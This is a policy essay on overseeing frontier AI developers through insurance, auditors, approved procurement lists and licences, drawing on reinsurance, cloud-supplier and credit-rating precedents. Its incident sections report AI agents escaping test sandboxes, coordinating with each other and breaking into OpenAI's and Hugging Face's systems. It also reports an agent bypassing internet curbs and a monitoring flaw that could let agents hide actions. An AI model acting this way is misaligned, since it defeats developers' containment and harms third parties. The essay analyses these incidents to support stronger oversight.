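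Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds, this would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Investors might also stay away because they didn't understand the risk, or because an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their technology shares at the same time. Reti runs a company that measures AI risk, so he would benefit if this market developed.

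### When insurers make good inspectors

People who want insurers to supervise AI companies often point to fire insurance. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes how Benjamin Franklin's insurance company encouraged brick houses in Philadelphia, and how insurers later paid for safety tests of electrical equipment and cars. All three writers have worked for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk.

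The usual objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tries to work out when insurers' supervision outweighs it. He did this research before joining the start-up.

He begins with the incentives a company has without insurance. If it is already careful enough, insurance can only make it more careless, so insurers have something to correct only when it takes too little care. He finds many reasons to expect this of frontier developers. They are racing for customers, competitors benefit from their safety research, and a large enough accident would bankrupt them. They may also be overconfident, since the company most willing to go ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. These reasons apply mainly to harm to outsiders. Customers will punish a developer whose model gives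 bad answers, so insurers can add less there.

Trout argues that how well insurers do the job depends partly on the type of policyholder. Frontier developers are good policyholders in this respect because there are so few that an insurer could study each one closely. But a rich developer could set up its own captive insurer, as Google and Microsoft already have, and a captive won't challenge its parent. He would ban captives owned by a single developer from providing the compulsory cover.

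Frontier AI does badly on the next condition, liability. A liability insurer pays when its client loses a lawsuit, so it may benefit more from good lawyers than from good safety engineers. Trout's remedy is to apply the nuclear industry's rule to AI developers, making them liable without proof of negligence. No American law does this for frontier AI. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have assigned liability more clearly, and the state's later law only required developers to report their risks and safeguards.

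Trout also asks whether insurance makes other people behave worse. Kidnappers, for example, may demand a bigger ransom if they know an insurer will pay. He expects adversaries to cause less trouble in AI than in computer security, provided AI systems aren't scheming against their developers. That is a big condition after this summer's escapes from test environments, and criminals will misuse models even if the systems aren't scheming.

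AI risk also changes quickly, so insurers may learn little from a January inspection about the model on sale in June. They would have to keep testing models throughout the year. This is feasible because attacking a model in a test costs much less than testing a nuclear reactor to destruction, but the developer would have to give them access.

Insurers can't spread the risk of a catastrophic loss across thousands of similar customers. This gives them a strong reason to prevent it, but it also means most would rather not cover it at all. Trout therefore thinks the government will have to make the cover compulsory.

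He is less worried about the lack of past losses. He notes that nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which he considers roughly right, while a government report estimated one every 20,000 years. The comparison depends heavily on what counts as serious. At the insurers' rate, 100 reactors would have a serious incident every four years, yet the United States has had only one meltdown at a power reactor since 1970. The insurers may have been right about lesser incidents, but that is limited evidence that insurers can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

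Finally, Trout prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders), because competing insurers can win customers by charging too little or asking too few questions, and none of them wants to pay for research that helps the rest. If the developers won't form a mutual, the government could make insurers run a joint company.

A mutual with only five or so members would have its own problems. Trout argues that no single developer would control the board. Even so, all of them might prefer easy standards. They would also judge any new competitor, which couldn't operate without their insurance. Someone would have to supervise the mutual, and a government able to do that well might be able to license the developers itself.

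Trout accepts that most of his conditions would therefore need a new law. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), though they accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm. Trout's summary of the failures that they and other critics have collected includes insurers that charged too little to gain market share, failed to work together, and encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information. Several of these failures come from competition, which is why Trout's case depends so heavily on having a single insurer.

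### The cyber-insurance record

The most relevant recent example is cyber insurance, which covers the cost of hacking. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand this coverage. The government hoped insurers would use claims to learn which protections worked and offer discounts to companies that had them.

This mostly didn't happen, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). Cyber insurers sent customers long questionnaires but rarely tested their computers. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, and still have old accounts without it. Most insurers set premiums mainly by a company's revenue and industry, so better security hardly reduced the price. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many now refuse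 to cover some of the worst attacks, including those by foreign states.

Insurance sometimes made it harder to learn from cyberattacks. Trout, who takes the other side of this argument, acknowledges that some insurers supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because a written report might have helped someone sue. This protected the insurer financially but left the company less able to prevent another attack.

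Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to develop in the same way. Companies hide their failures, past incidents soon become outdated, and AI is at least as hard to inspect as an ordinary computer network. They conclude that governments should require incident reports, audits and tests from the start. Congress didn't pass a reporting law for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the government's meeting.

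Their account may be a little too pessimistic. Tech Policy Press points out that insurers helped make multi-factor authentication common. Trout adds that insurers have begun scanning customers' systems continuously and that cyber insurance is profitable. But insurers can profit by charging enough overall, even if companies don't suffer fewer attacks.

Trout also argues that crude premiums would do some good. If premiums rose with a developer's sales, the cost might slow the race between developers. Such premiums would work like a tax, and a careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one of the same size.

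The best reason to expect insurance to work differently for frontier developers is that there are so few of them. A cyber insurer may have thousands of customers, and a proper inspection could cost more than a small business pays in premiums. An insurer with five frontier developers could afford to keep engineers at each one. The cyber record is therefore a stronger argument against relying on the insurers of hospitals and other deployers, which also have many customers to inspect, than against relying on a specialised insurer for developers.

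### Who should pay the auditor

The FRONTIER Act would have private verifiers assess the largest developers. Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that, under this kind of scheme, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier that failed a model could lose its customer to a more lenient rival. Connecticut's new pilot, in which the state can approve up to five verifiers, will face the same danger. Tech Policy Press notes that many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on a few AI companies.

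The essay's remedy is compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own capital, whereas a verifier might lose only some of its reputation.

Supporters of verifiers can partly answer this by pointing to the FRONTIER Act. Under the Act, the government would decide how much risk is acceptable and the verifier would only check whether a model met that standard, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. This limits leniency when the standard is exact, but a verifier judging whether a developer's security is "adequate" still has plenty of room to be lenient. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* leaves open whether there should be one verifier or several, but concedes that competition suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones.

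An opinion article in Fortune (2026) compares the verifiers to the auditors of public companies. Public companies also pay their auditors, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Arthur Andersen, for example, gave HIH a clean report less than a year before the company collapsed.

Insurers can face the same pressure. Unless there was only one insurer, a developer could choose the one that asked the fewest questions. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a careless insurer has about a 90% chance of going ten years without having to pay for one. Its managers could collect their bonuses and leave before anyone discovered that they had been careless.

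A simpler way to make verifiers independent is for the regulator to choose the verifier for each developer, pay it from a levy on the industry and recheck a sample of its work. Economists tested almost the same arrangement with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories often reported that emissions were within the limit when they weren't. Auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund were much more truthful, and the factories they checked cut their pollution. Measuring smoke from a chimney is easier than judging an AI model, but Congress could add the same rules to the FRONTIER Act without waiting for an insurance market to develop.

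## Harm that occurs before or without a sale

A verifier that examined only products would have missed the best-known AI incidents of 2026, even if it were completely independent, because those incidents happened while developers were training and testing models.

Reinsurance regulators rarely face this problem, because the harm a reinsurer causes falls mostly on insurers that have bought cover from it, so rules on those purchases address most of the risk. Even 777 Re's investments in its owner's businesses endangered the A-CAP insurers only because those insurers had passed their annuities to 777 Re.

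With AI, the victim does not have to be a customer. OpenAI's agents would have been just as dangerous to Hugging Face if the two companies had never dealt with each other. A model can cause harm while its developer is training or testing it, while the developer's staff are using it, after someone steals a copy, or after the developer publishes it for anyone to download.

### Training and testing

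In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The AI agents running on these models should have had no access to the internet and no way of communicating with each other, but they got around both restrictions and broke into OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents that had communicated and about 700 that had joined the attack in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that the company did not intend to release.

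The news led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models got into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Google and Meta have acknowledged similar incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026), and Meta's also happened in a test with Irregular.

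On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. This was far less harmful than breaking into Hugging Face, but OpenAI's safety plan had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

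| Event | When it began | When the developer understood it | When the developer told the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intrusions by Anthropic's models | April, for the earliest | 24 July | 30 July |
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11 July, after warning signs in May | 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI's training run | 20 September | Within hours of a reviewer seeing the alert | Late September |

Even if Kenya's approved list had existed at the time, no Kenyan deployer would have broken the rules, and inspectors would have found nothing wrong in any deployer's records. Kenya could have influenced the tests only by making good internal practice a condition of staying on the list.

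The incidents suggest that this condition should require developers to monitor tests as closely as products. OpenAI had systems that monitor its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on the tests that went wrong. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight, but the requirement would still have been worth having. Kenya could also require proof that automatic shutdowns work, which might have shortened the September incident.

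Kenya would then need to detect when a developer had broken the condition. A duty to report incidents covers only those the developer knows about. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't realise how much the agents were communicating. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. By mid-October OpenAI's public page listed 19 incidents. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI identified or published them months later, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026).

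A duty to search would therefore help more than a shorter reporting deadline. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. It could probably have found the April incidents much sooner if somebody had required it to look.

Outside investigators can help too, but how much depends on their access. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate, which excluded the earlier training incidents and the later break-in to its own systems. It could also remove confidential information from the report. METR says that any important removals are noted in the report and that it took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. METR also admits that it chose some of the wording partly out of concern that companies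 might be discouraged from inviting investigators in future.

Few investigators would admit this pressure so openly, but any investigator who needs an invitation will feel it. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Before listing developers, Kenya could require them to agree to this and to let the investigators choose the dates.

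Removing OpenAI from Kenya's list in July would have been an awkward penalty, because hospitals would have lost products that were much safer than the research model. OpenAI found that the safeguards around ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems in this kind of test. Kenya would do better to forbid new contracts until an outside reviewer had confirmed the repairs.

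An approved list could make these accidents more common. Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. If 30 countries each demanded their own hacking test before listing a model, that would create 30 more chances for a model to escape. Kenya should accept an existing test where it can, and check both the evaluator's conclusions and how well the evaluator contained the model.

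### Use inside the developer's company

Internal deployment means using a model only within the company that made it. The model may write code, analyse data or help to design its successor. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why this can be riskier than selling the model. Companies sometimes give their own staff versions that comply with any request, and may let these versions read private code or start new training runs.

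Kwon and Casper found three gaps in AI rules as they stood in January 2026. They reviewed the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, the Californian and New York laws, and a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

The rules often leave it unclear which internal uses they cover. The Senate bill would require developers to hand over code, data and models on request, but its ban on deploying a model illegally would apply only once the model left the developer's custody. The two state laws cover internal use. They call for a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act probably covers most internal use, because it includes systems that a company puts into service for itself, though nobody has tested this reading.

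Another gap is that regulators assess models at fixed moments, while internal models change all the time. A developer could assess a model in January, then train it further and add new tools every day in February. By March it might be much more capable, even though no single change was big enough to require a new report. The EU's code requires developers to update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially, but the developer decides what is material.

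The remaining gap is information about internal models. Customers, researchers and journalists find faults in products, but they can't see these models. California and New York require large developers to submit confidential summaries of internal risks every quarter, but not the test results behind them. New York also requires these developers to register before they develop a model there, which identifies the companies to watch but not the models they are using.

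An approved list could fix the problem of scope fairly easily. Kenya could write its conditions to cover any internal model at least as capable as the one the developer wants to sell, and require continuous records of major changes. Getting reliable information would be harder, because Kenya would have to depend on the developer, an outside reviewer or an employee willing to speak up. California's law protects some of these employees, but New York's does not. Kenya can't protect an engineer in San Francisco from dismissal, but it could refuse to list a developer that punishes staff for contacting foreign regulators.

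Kwon and Casper mention a penalty that would suit an approved list well. A regulator could stop a company from releasing models to outsiders until the company shows it is following the rules internally. Kenya could block sales in Kenya on the same condition. But a model that speeds up a developer's research might be worth far more to it than the whole Kenyan market, so a developer forced to choose would probably keep using the model and give up the sales.

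OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on a single test before internal use. OpenAI let some staff use a model trained for long tasks and found new kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access and used the failures to design better tests. This was good practice, but a list based on the earlier tests alone would have been wrong about the model's safety.

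### Theft

Models that developers keep to themselves may be more capable than anything on sale, which makes them attractive to thieves and foreign spies. Kwon and Casper describe protections such as keeping development computers off the internet, limiting who can use a model, and watching for disloyal staff. These protections cost money and slow the work, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to do too little.

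An approved list can help prevent theft. Kenya could require an outside specialist to check a developer's security before the developer is listed, and every year after that. The check should include models that are not for sale, because otherwise a developer could protect its products well and leave its best research model exposed.

Purchasing rules also work fairly well when customers hold copies of a model. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of one of its models. Kenya could require any deployer with its own copy to store it securely and record who has access to it. But most deployers use models that run on someone else's servers, so they have no copy that could be stolen.

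The list can do much less after a theft. The thief doesn't need Kenya's approval, and removing the developer from the list won't get the model back. It would also give the next victim another reason to keep quiet. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology, though apparently not its models. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public learned about it only from a newspaper in July 2024. Kenya should therefore punish a developer more severely for hiding a theft than for suffering one.

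### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it without buying anything. Kenya's rule could still cover a hospital that downloads the model, because the rule applies to what deployers use as well as what they pay for. It wouldn't cover a criminal at home, or one in another country who attacks a Kenyan hospital.

The criminal can also change the model. In 2023 researchers undid most of the safety training in Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The developer can publish a safer version later, but it can't make anybody use it.

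OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities its agents used in July. OpenAI sells closed models, so it benefits if governments worry about open ones. But if its prediction is right, Kenya will face attackers with similar tools and will have no developer to complain to.

Kenya would at least learn about these models as soon as they were published. It could threaten to remove all of a developer's paid products from the list if the developer published a model that was too dangerous. The threat might influence a company that sells cloud services or other models in Kenya, but a developer that gives its models away and earns nothing there could ignore it.

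Barring every open model from the list would be a mistake. A Kenyan hospital can run an open model on its own computers, which keeps patients' records in the building, and a local company can adapt one to Swahili. The list should exclude only models whose abilities would be dangerous in a criminal's hands, though Kenya would need a foreign evaluator to identify those models.

### What a licence would have covered

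A licence to release a model would have missed most of these events too. Under Gottheimer's bill, for example, OpenAI would have had nothing to submit to the NSA in July, because it had no plans to release the model behind the attack. In September it stopped the run before the model was finished. Anthropic's intrusions happened during the kind of testing that a release licence would require.

| Route to harm | Accredited procurement | Licence to release | Licence to develop |
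| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training and testing | Only through conditions on the developer's internal practice | Not covered | Covered, if it includes test environments |
| Internal use | Only through the same conditions | Not covered | Covered, if it continues after training |
| Theft | Can require good security before listing | Comes too late if the theft happens before release | Can require good security before training |
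| Open publication | Covers deployers but not private users | Covered, for developers at home | Adds little to a release licence |

Open publication is the exception, because the release itself creates the danger. A home regulator can prevent that danger completely by refusing permission, unless someone steals the model first.

Accredited procurement and release licences also give developers a reason to keep their most capable models inside the company, because the rules begin only when a developer sells or releases a model. Kwon and Casper warn that oversight of such internal models is weakest.

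Drug trials are another precedent for a licence to develop. American drug companies must send regulators their plans for clinical trials before the trials start, long before they have anything to sell. But a similar licence for AI would not necessarily have prevented the incidents. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment before July, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about, so a government inspector would probably have approved the environment too.

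The inspector could have been more useful a few days later, after the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and restarted its hacking tests by 8 July, without understanding how much the agents had been communicating. A licence could have required the regulator's consent before the restart, and a regulator who asked for a full explanation might have discovered the warning signs from May.

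Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the restart in the autumn either. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October and that OpenAI announced this on 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs. A licensing authority could have required that verification before training resumed.

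OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training. A regulator of development therefore can't expect every unfinished model to behave well, and should concentrate on whether the developer can contain one that behaves badly. It would also have to monitor development continuously, because requiring approval for every small change would halt research.

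None of the three American proposals compared earlier would fully create such a licence. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power depends on an imminent catastrophe, and in July OpenAI didn't know what was happening until the attack on Hugging Face was over. The tests that the SAFE draft requires before internal use might not have helped, because the July breach happened during a test.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is seeking a similar result in court. Infostart's *Próbaperek* (2026) reports that he has asked for a temporary order forbidding OpenAI to develop new models without safeguards approved by an outside party. If he succeeds, OpenAI will need something close to a licence to develop new models, at the request of a state where it has customers but is not headquartered. Unlike a Kenyan court, an American court can enforce such an order against an American company.

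## What happens when a few suppliers serve everyone

Even a government that can stop a developer may decide not to, because everyone who depends on the developer's models would suffer too. An approved list works only if developers believe the regulator would remove them.

### Why refusal is hard

Suppose 100 Kenyan hospitals use AI models from approved developers. The largest developer supplies 40 of them and the smallest supplies five. Switching to another model costs a hospital $1 million, mostly for retesting its software and retraining its staff. The regulator then learns that both developers protect their models poorly against theft, and estimates the expected harm at $10 million for each developer.

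Removing the small developer would cost the hospitals $5 million, so it is worth doing. Removing the large one would cost them $40 million, so the regulator would probably leave it on the list. The large developer would have to be four times as dangerous before removing it made sense. A regulator might still remove it to deter the others, but the developer has good reason to doubt it.

A single hospital has even less power, because it has to take the developer's standard terms or choose among a handful of rivals. It may also depend on a developer without knowing it, and replacing one software supplier with another makes it no safer if both rent the same model. The Pentagon was able to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it had other developers to buy from.

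Many of the systems that matter most to UK financial firms already depend on outside suppliers. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, found that third-party AI reaches 53% of these "high-materiality" systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

Deployers can lose a model even if their own regulator does nothing, as happened to customers of Claude Fable 5 in June. So hospitals need a backup model in any case, and a regulator can threaten a developer more convincingly when the hospitals it oversees have one.

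Financial regulators have several times begun with rules for buyers and later supervised the suppliers directly. Their reasons differed, and concentration was not always the main one.

### Reinsurance in Europe

Before 2005, EU countries regulated reinsurers in very different ways. Britain and Denmark supervised them much like ordinary insurers, while Germany, France and the Netherlands did not require a licence. Some supervisors used the indirect method, looking at a reinsurer only when they checked whether an insurer's contract with it was adequate.

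Oxera's *Reinsurance in the EU* (2005) quotes a 2002 KPMG study for the European Commission, which found that unregulated reinsurance markets had not seemed riskier than regulated ones. Insurers apparently agreed, since unregulated reinsurers did not have to accept lower premiums. Oxera adds that the few insolvencies had often happened in regulated markets.

This is some of the best evidence for leaving the oversight of reinsurers to their customers. But reinsurers fail so rarely that a few decades without trouble prove little. The evidence from premiums also depends on insurers judging reinsurers well, which the agents at Transit did not do.

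The European Commission's *Extended Impact Assessment* (2004) includes KPMG's arguments for and against a common system of reinsurance supervision. The arguments in favor were that it would save reinsurers from dealing with several supervisors, help insurers choose among reinsurers and strengthen Europe in trade talks. The arguments against were that the buyers of reinsurance were professionals, supervisors struggled to hire people who understood reinsurance, and strict rules might drive companies offshore.

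The industry wanted a voluntary "passport" that would let a reinsurer meeting common standards sell throughout the EU. Reinsurers that didn't apply could carry on under existing national rules. The passport would differ from a compulsory licence mainly when a supervisor withdrew its approval. A reinsurer that lost its passport would lose some advantages but could keep trading, while one that lost a compulsory licence would have to stop.

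In its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004), the European Commission chose licensing, arguing that supervisors needed the power to remove unsuitable companies and that a voluntary system based on disclosure had no tangible sanctions.

However, the Commission never seriously considered a strict indirect system. It combined a recommendation on indirect supervision with voluntary disclosure in a single option and rejected both. The American system of credit and collateral has plenty of sanctions, but the Commission saw collateral as a trade barrier and wanted to abolish it. Its decision is therefore weak evidence against strict indirect supervision.

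Most of the Commission's complaints were about the confusion and expense of having so many national systems. Concentration played only a small part, although Munich Re and Swiss Re collected half the premiums of the world's ten largest reinsurers in 2004, and the Commission worried that a reinsurer's failure could spread through the financial system.

Under the European Union's *Directive 2005/68/EC* (2005), a reinsurer needed only one licence, from the country where it had its head office. Other EU countries could no longer require their own licence, check the reinsurer's finances or make it post collateral. Direct supervision thus replaced much of the indirect supervision. If the German supervisor misjudged a German reinsurer, the French supervisor no longer had its main ways of protecting French insurers.

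The EU still uses the indirect method for reinsurers from outside the EU. Its insurance authority, EIOPA (2024), prepared a supervisory statement on these reinsurers that deals mainly with the insurers that buy from them. Insurance Europe, the industry's federation, called the plan for such a statement disproportionate because it was based on a few isolated failures.

Solvency II replaced the directive in 2016 and kept the single licence. No large European reinsurer has become insolvent since 2005, but KPMG's findings gave reason to expect much the same without the directive. The clearest result is that reinsurers licensed in the EU no longer have to post collateral for customers in other EU countries, which saves them money but doesn't show that they are safer.

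### Banks and their technology suppliers

Concentration was the main reason for the next change. Banks and insurers now run much of their business on computers they rent from a few cloud companies. Regulators had already told them to check these suppliers, secure the right to inspect them, and plan for outages. A bank could do all this and still not know that most of its competitors relied on the same data centre.

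HM Treasury (2024) explains that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had been watching this danger since 2017. In 2021 the committee concluded that reliance on a few suppliers could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw those suppliers more directly. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* reports that Nikhil Rathi, the head of the FCA, gave the same reason when oversight began, saying that one failure can affect the whole system if the same suppliers serve thousands of firms.

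The European Union passed the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) in 2022. Since January 2025, it has required each financial firm to keep a register of its technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the EU's three financial authorities combined these registers to find the suppliers that mattered most. They looked at how many important functions depended on each supplier and how easily customers could replace it, and they let the supplier respond before deciding.

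The rule on buyers thus gave regulators the information they needed to supervise the suppliers. An office that kept Kenya's approved list could use hospitals' records in the same way to learn which developers are the ones whose removal would do the most harm.

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First designations | 18 November 2025 | 10 July 2026, in force from 13 July |
| Number of suppliers | 19 on the first list | 9, in two rounds |
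| Examples | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Deutsche Telekom, SAP | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, Bloomberg |
| Who oversees them | The three European financial authorities | The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA |
| Strongest sanction | National authorities can make financial firms stop using the service | Regulators can forbid the supplier to serve financial firms |
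| Companies that only develop AI | None | None |

A supplier doesn't need a licence to start selling to banks under either system. In the EU, the overseers can demand documents and inspect premises. If a supplier refuses to cooperate, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. But if they find a weakness, they can only recommend a fix. If the supplier ignores the recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it.

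A designated supplier from outside the EU must also set up a European subsidiary within a year, or financial firms are not allowed to use it. So the strongest European powers over suppliers still work through their customers, and ordering every bank in Europe to leave Microsoft would be just as disruptive as removing the largest developer from Kenya's list. The main advantage of direct oversight is that regulators can find a problem early and press for repairs while the service keeps running.

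Both systems leave the older duties in place. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) states that financial firms remain responsible for the risks their suppliers create. Keeping these duties is better than what Europe did with reinsurance, because customers still have some protection if the supplier's overseers make a mistake.

It is too early to judge the results. A Google Cloud outage disrupted European financial companies for several hours in October, and Microsoft had a 24-hour outage in November, when both companies had been on the European list for about a year. Outages will happen under any supervisor, so it is more useful to ask whether banks recovered faster than they would have before, but nobody has published evidence on that.

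### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. For decades American regulators controlled the agencies almost entirely through the investors who used their ratings.

The rules on credit ratings came very close to accredited procurement. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began letting brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from a "nationally recognized" agency. Other regulators copied the idea for banks, insurers and money market funds. An agency without this recognition could still publish ratings, but regulated investors couldn't use them to meet the rules.

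SEC staff recognized rating agencies by letter, based mainly on whether the market already trusted them. The staff had little power to examine how an agency reached its ratings or to address its conflict of interest, which arose because the companies selling the bonds chose and paid the agency. Investors had a reason not to complain, because a high rating let them hold a profitable bond with less capital.

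The large agencies rated the energy company Enron as a safe investment until four days before it went bankrupt in 2001. Congress responded in 2006 with a law that created formal registration for agencies and let the SEC inspect them. The law came before the financial crisis, but too late to prevent it. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

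The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added yearly inspections of credit rating agencies and required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules. In Europe, bank supervisors had recognised rating agencies whose ratings banks could use, but most other oversight was voluntary until a 2009 regulation made registration compulsory. European lawmakers said the rating agencies had been too slow to reflect worsening markets in their ratings. A single European authority, ESMA, has supervised the agencies since 2011.

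Events in July 2010 show how hard it is to refuse a concentrated group of suppliers. Dodd-Frank made rating agencies more liable for ratings that appeared in the official documents for new bonds. The large agencies then refused to let anyone print their ratings there. SEC rules required those ratings in the documents for bonds backed by loans, such as car loans, so companies couldn't sell these bonds to the public. Within days, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that they would not enforce the requirement for six months, and they later extended this indefinitely.

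The agencies won because their customers had no other suppliers. If Kenya demanded something that all the frontier developers disliked, each developer could stop selling there without coordinating with the others, and Kenya's hospitals would ask the government to back down.

Direct supervision has allowed narrower penalties. In 2015 the SEC suspended Standard & Poor's for a year from rating one class of commercial mortgage bonds but let the agency keep rating everything else. An AI regulator could similarly stop a developer from selling agents that operate computers without preventing hospitals from using its models to summarise notes.

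It is less clear whether supervision improved ratings. In a 2015 study, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang compared American corporate bond ratings before and after Dodd-Frank. They found that afterward the agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The agencies seem to have become more cautious to protect themselves. An AI developer under similar pressure might make its models refuse more harmless requests, which would look like safety but wouldn't make a stolen model any less dangerous.

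### Whether AI developers will be designated

No company that only develops AI was on the European or British list in late 2026. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop models, but they were listed mainly as cloud providers.

Officials expect this to change. UA.News' *EU may extend financial oversight to AI companies*, which summarises a Channel NewsAsia report, names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies not yet on the list. The director of joint oversight under DORA said AI companies were interested in the system and would probably meet its criteria in future. An official at the Irish central bank said their inclusion was only a matter of time. The head of the secretariat of the European Systemic Risk Board was more cautious, saying it could happen once financial firms used AI more widely.

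In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended earlier in 2026 that the government designate AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). The government has so far followed only the advice on cloud providers. A second round of designations in November added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply services such as investment software and payments. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports that the government expects the total to stay small.

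Designation would give regulators useful information about a developer's outages, security and dependence on particular data centres, but it would not substitute for a licence for frontier models. British oversight covers only those of a company's services that matter to the whole financial system. An overseer could ask whether a bank's AI model would withstand a cyberattack, but would have much less reason to ask about a research model that no bank used, such as the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

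Supervising the cloud host instead wouldn't fill this gap. Many deployers reach models through Amazon or Microsoft, so overseers can learn a lot from the host about whether a model stays available, but not about how the developer trained it or whether it behaved badly in tests.

### The risk of protecting incumbents

Direct supervision could also make concentration worse. Suppose a licence costs a developer $20 million a year in staff, tests and paperwork. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Investors will consider this when they decide whether to back a new competitor.

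The Commission saw something similar when it planned its reinsurance law. It tested several possible rules on data from about 400 reinsurers in 11 countries, including a fixed minimum fund of €3 million to €10 million. Some small reinsurers and many captives would have fallen short. A later test found that many of these companies had enough capital for the risks they ran but too little to meet the fixed minimum. The final law set the minimum at €3 million and let countries reduce it to €1 million for captives. The Commission also accepted that removing weak reinsurers could leave insurers with less choice.

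Designation avoids part of this problem because it applies only to suppliers that are already important. A small AI company would face no extra costs until it had many large customers. However, designation may also benefit the companies subject to it. KPMG listed a "quality mark" for European reinsurers as a benefit of supervision, and a bank choosing between two AI developers may well prefer the one with official overseers. That might explain why AI companies are interested. DORA lets a supplier ask for designation. British regulators sensibly forbid suppliers to advertise designation as an endorsement, but any bank can check the public list.

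A government that calls a company critical also admits that it would find it very hard to let the company stop operating. The company may then expect help in a crisis and take less care to avoid one.

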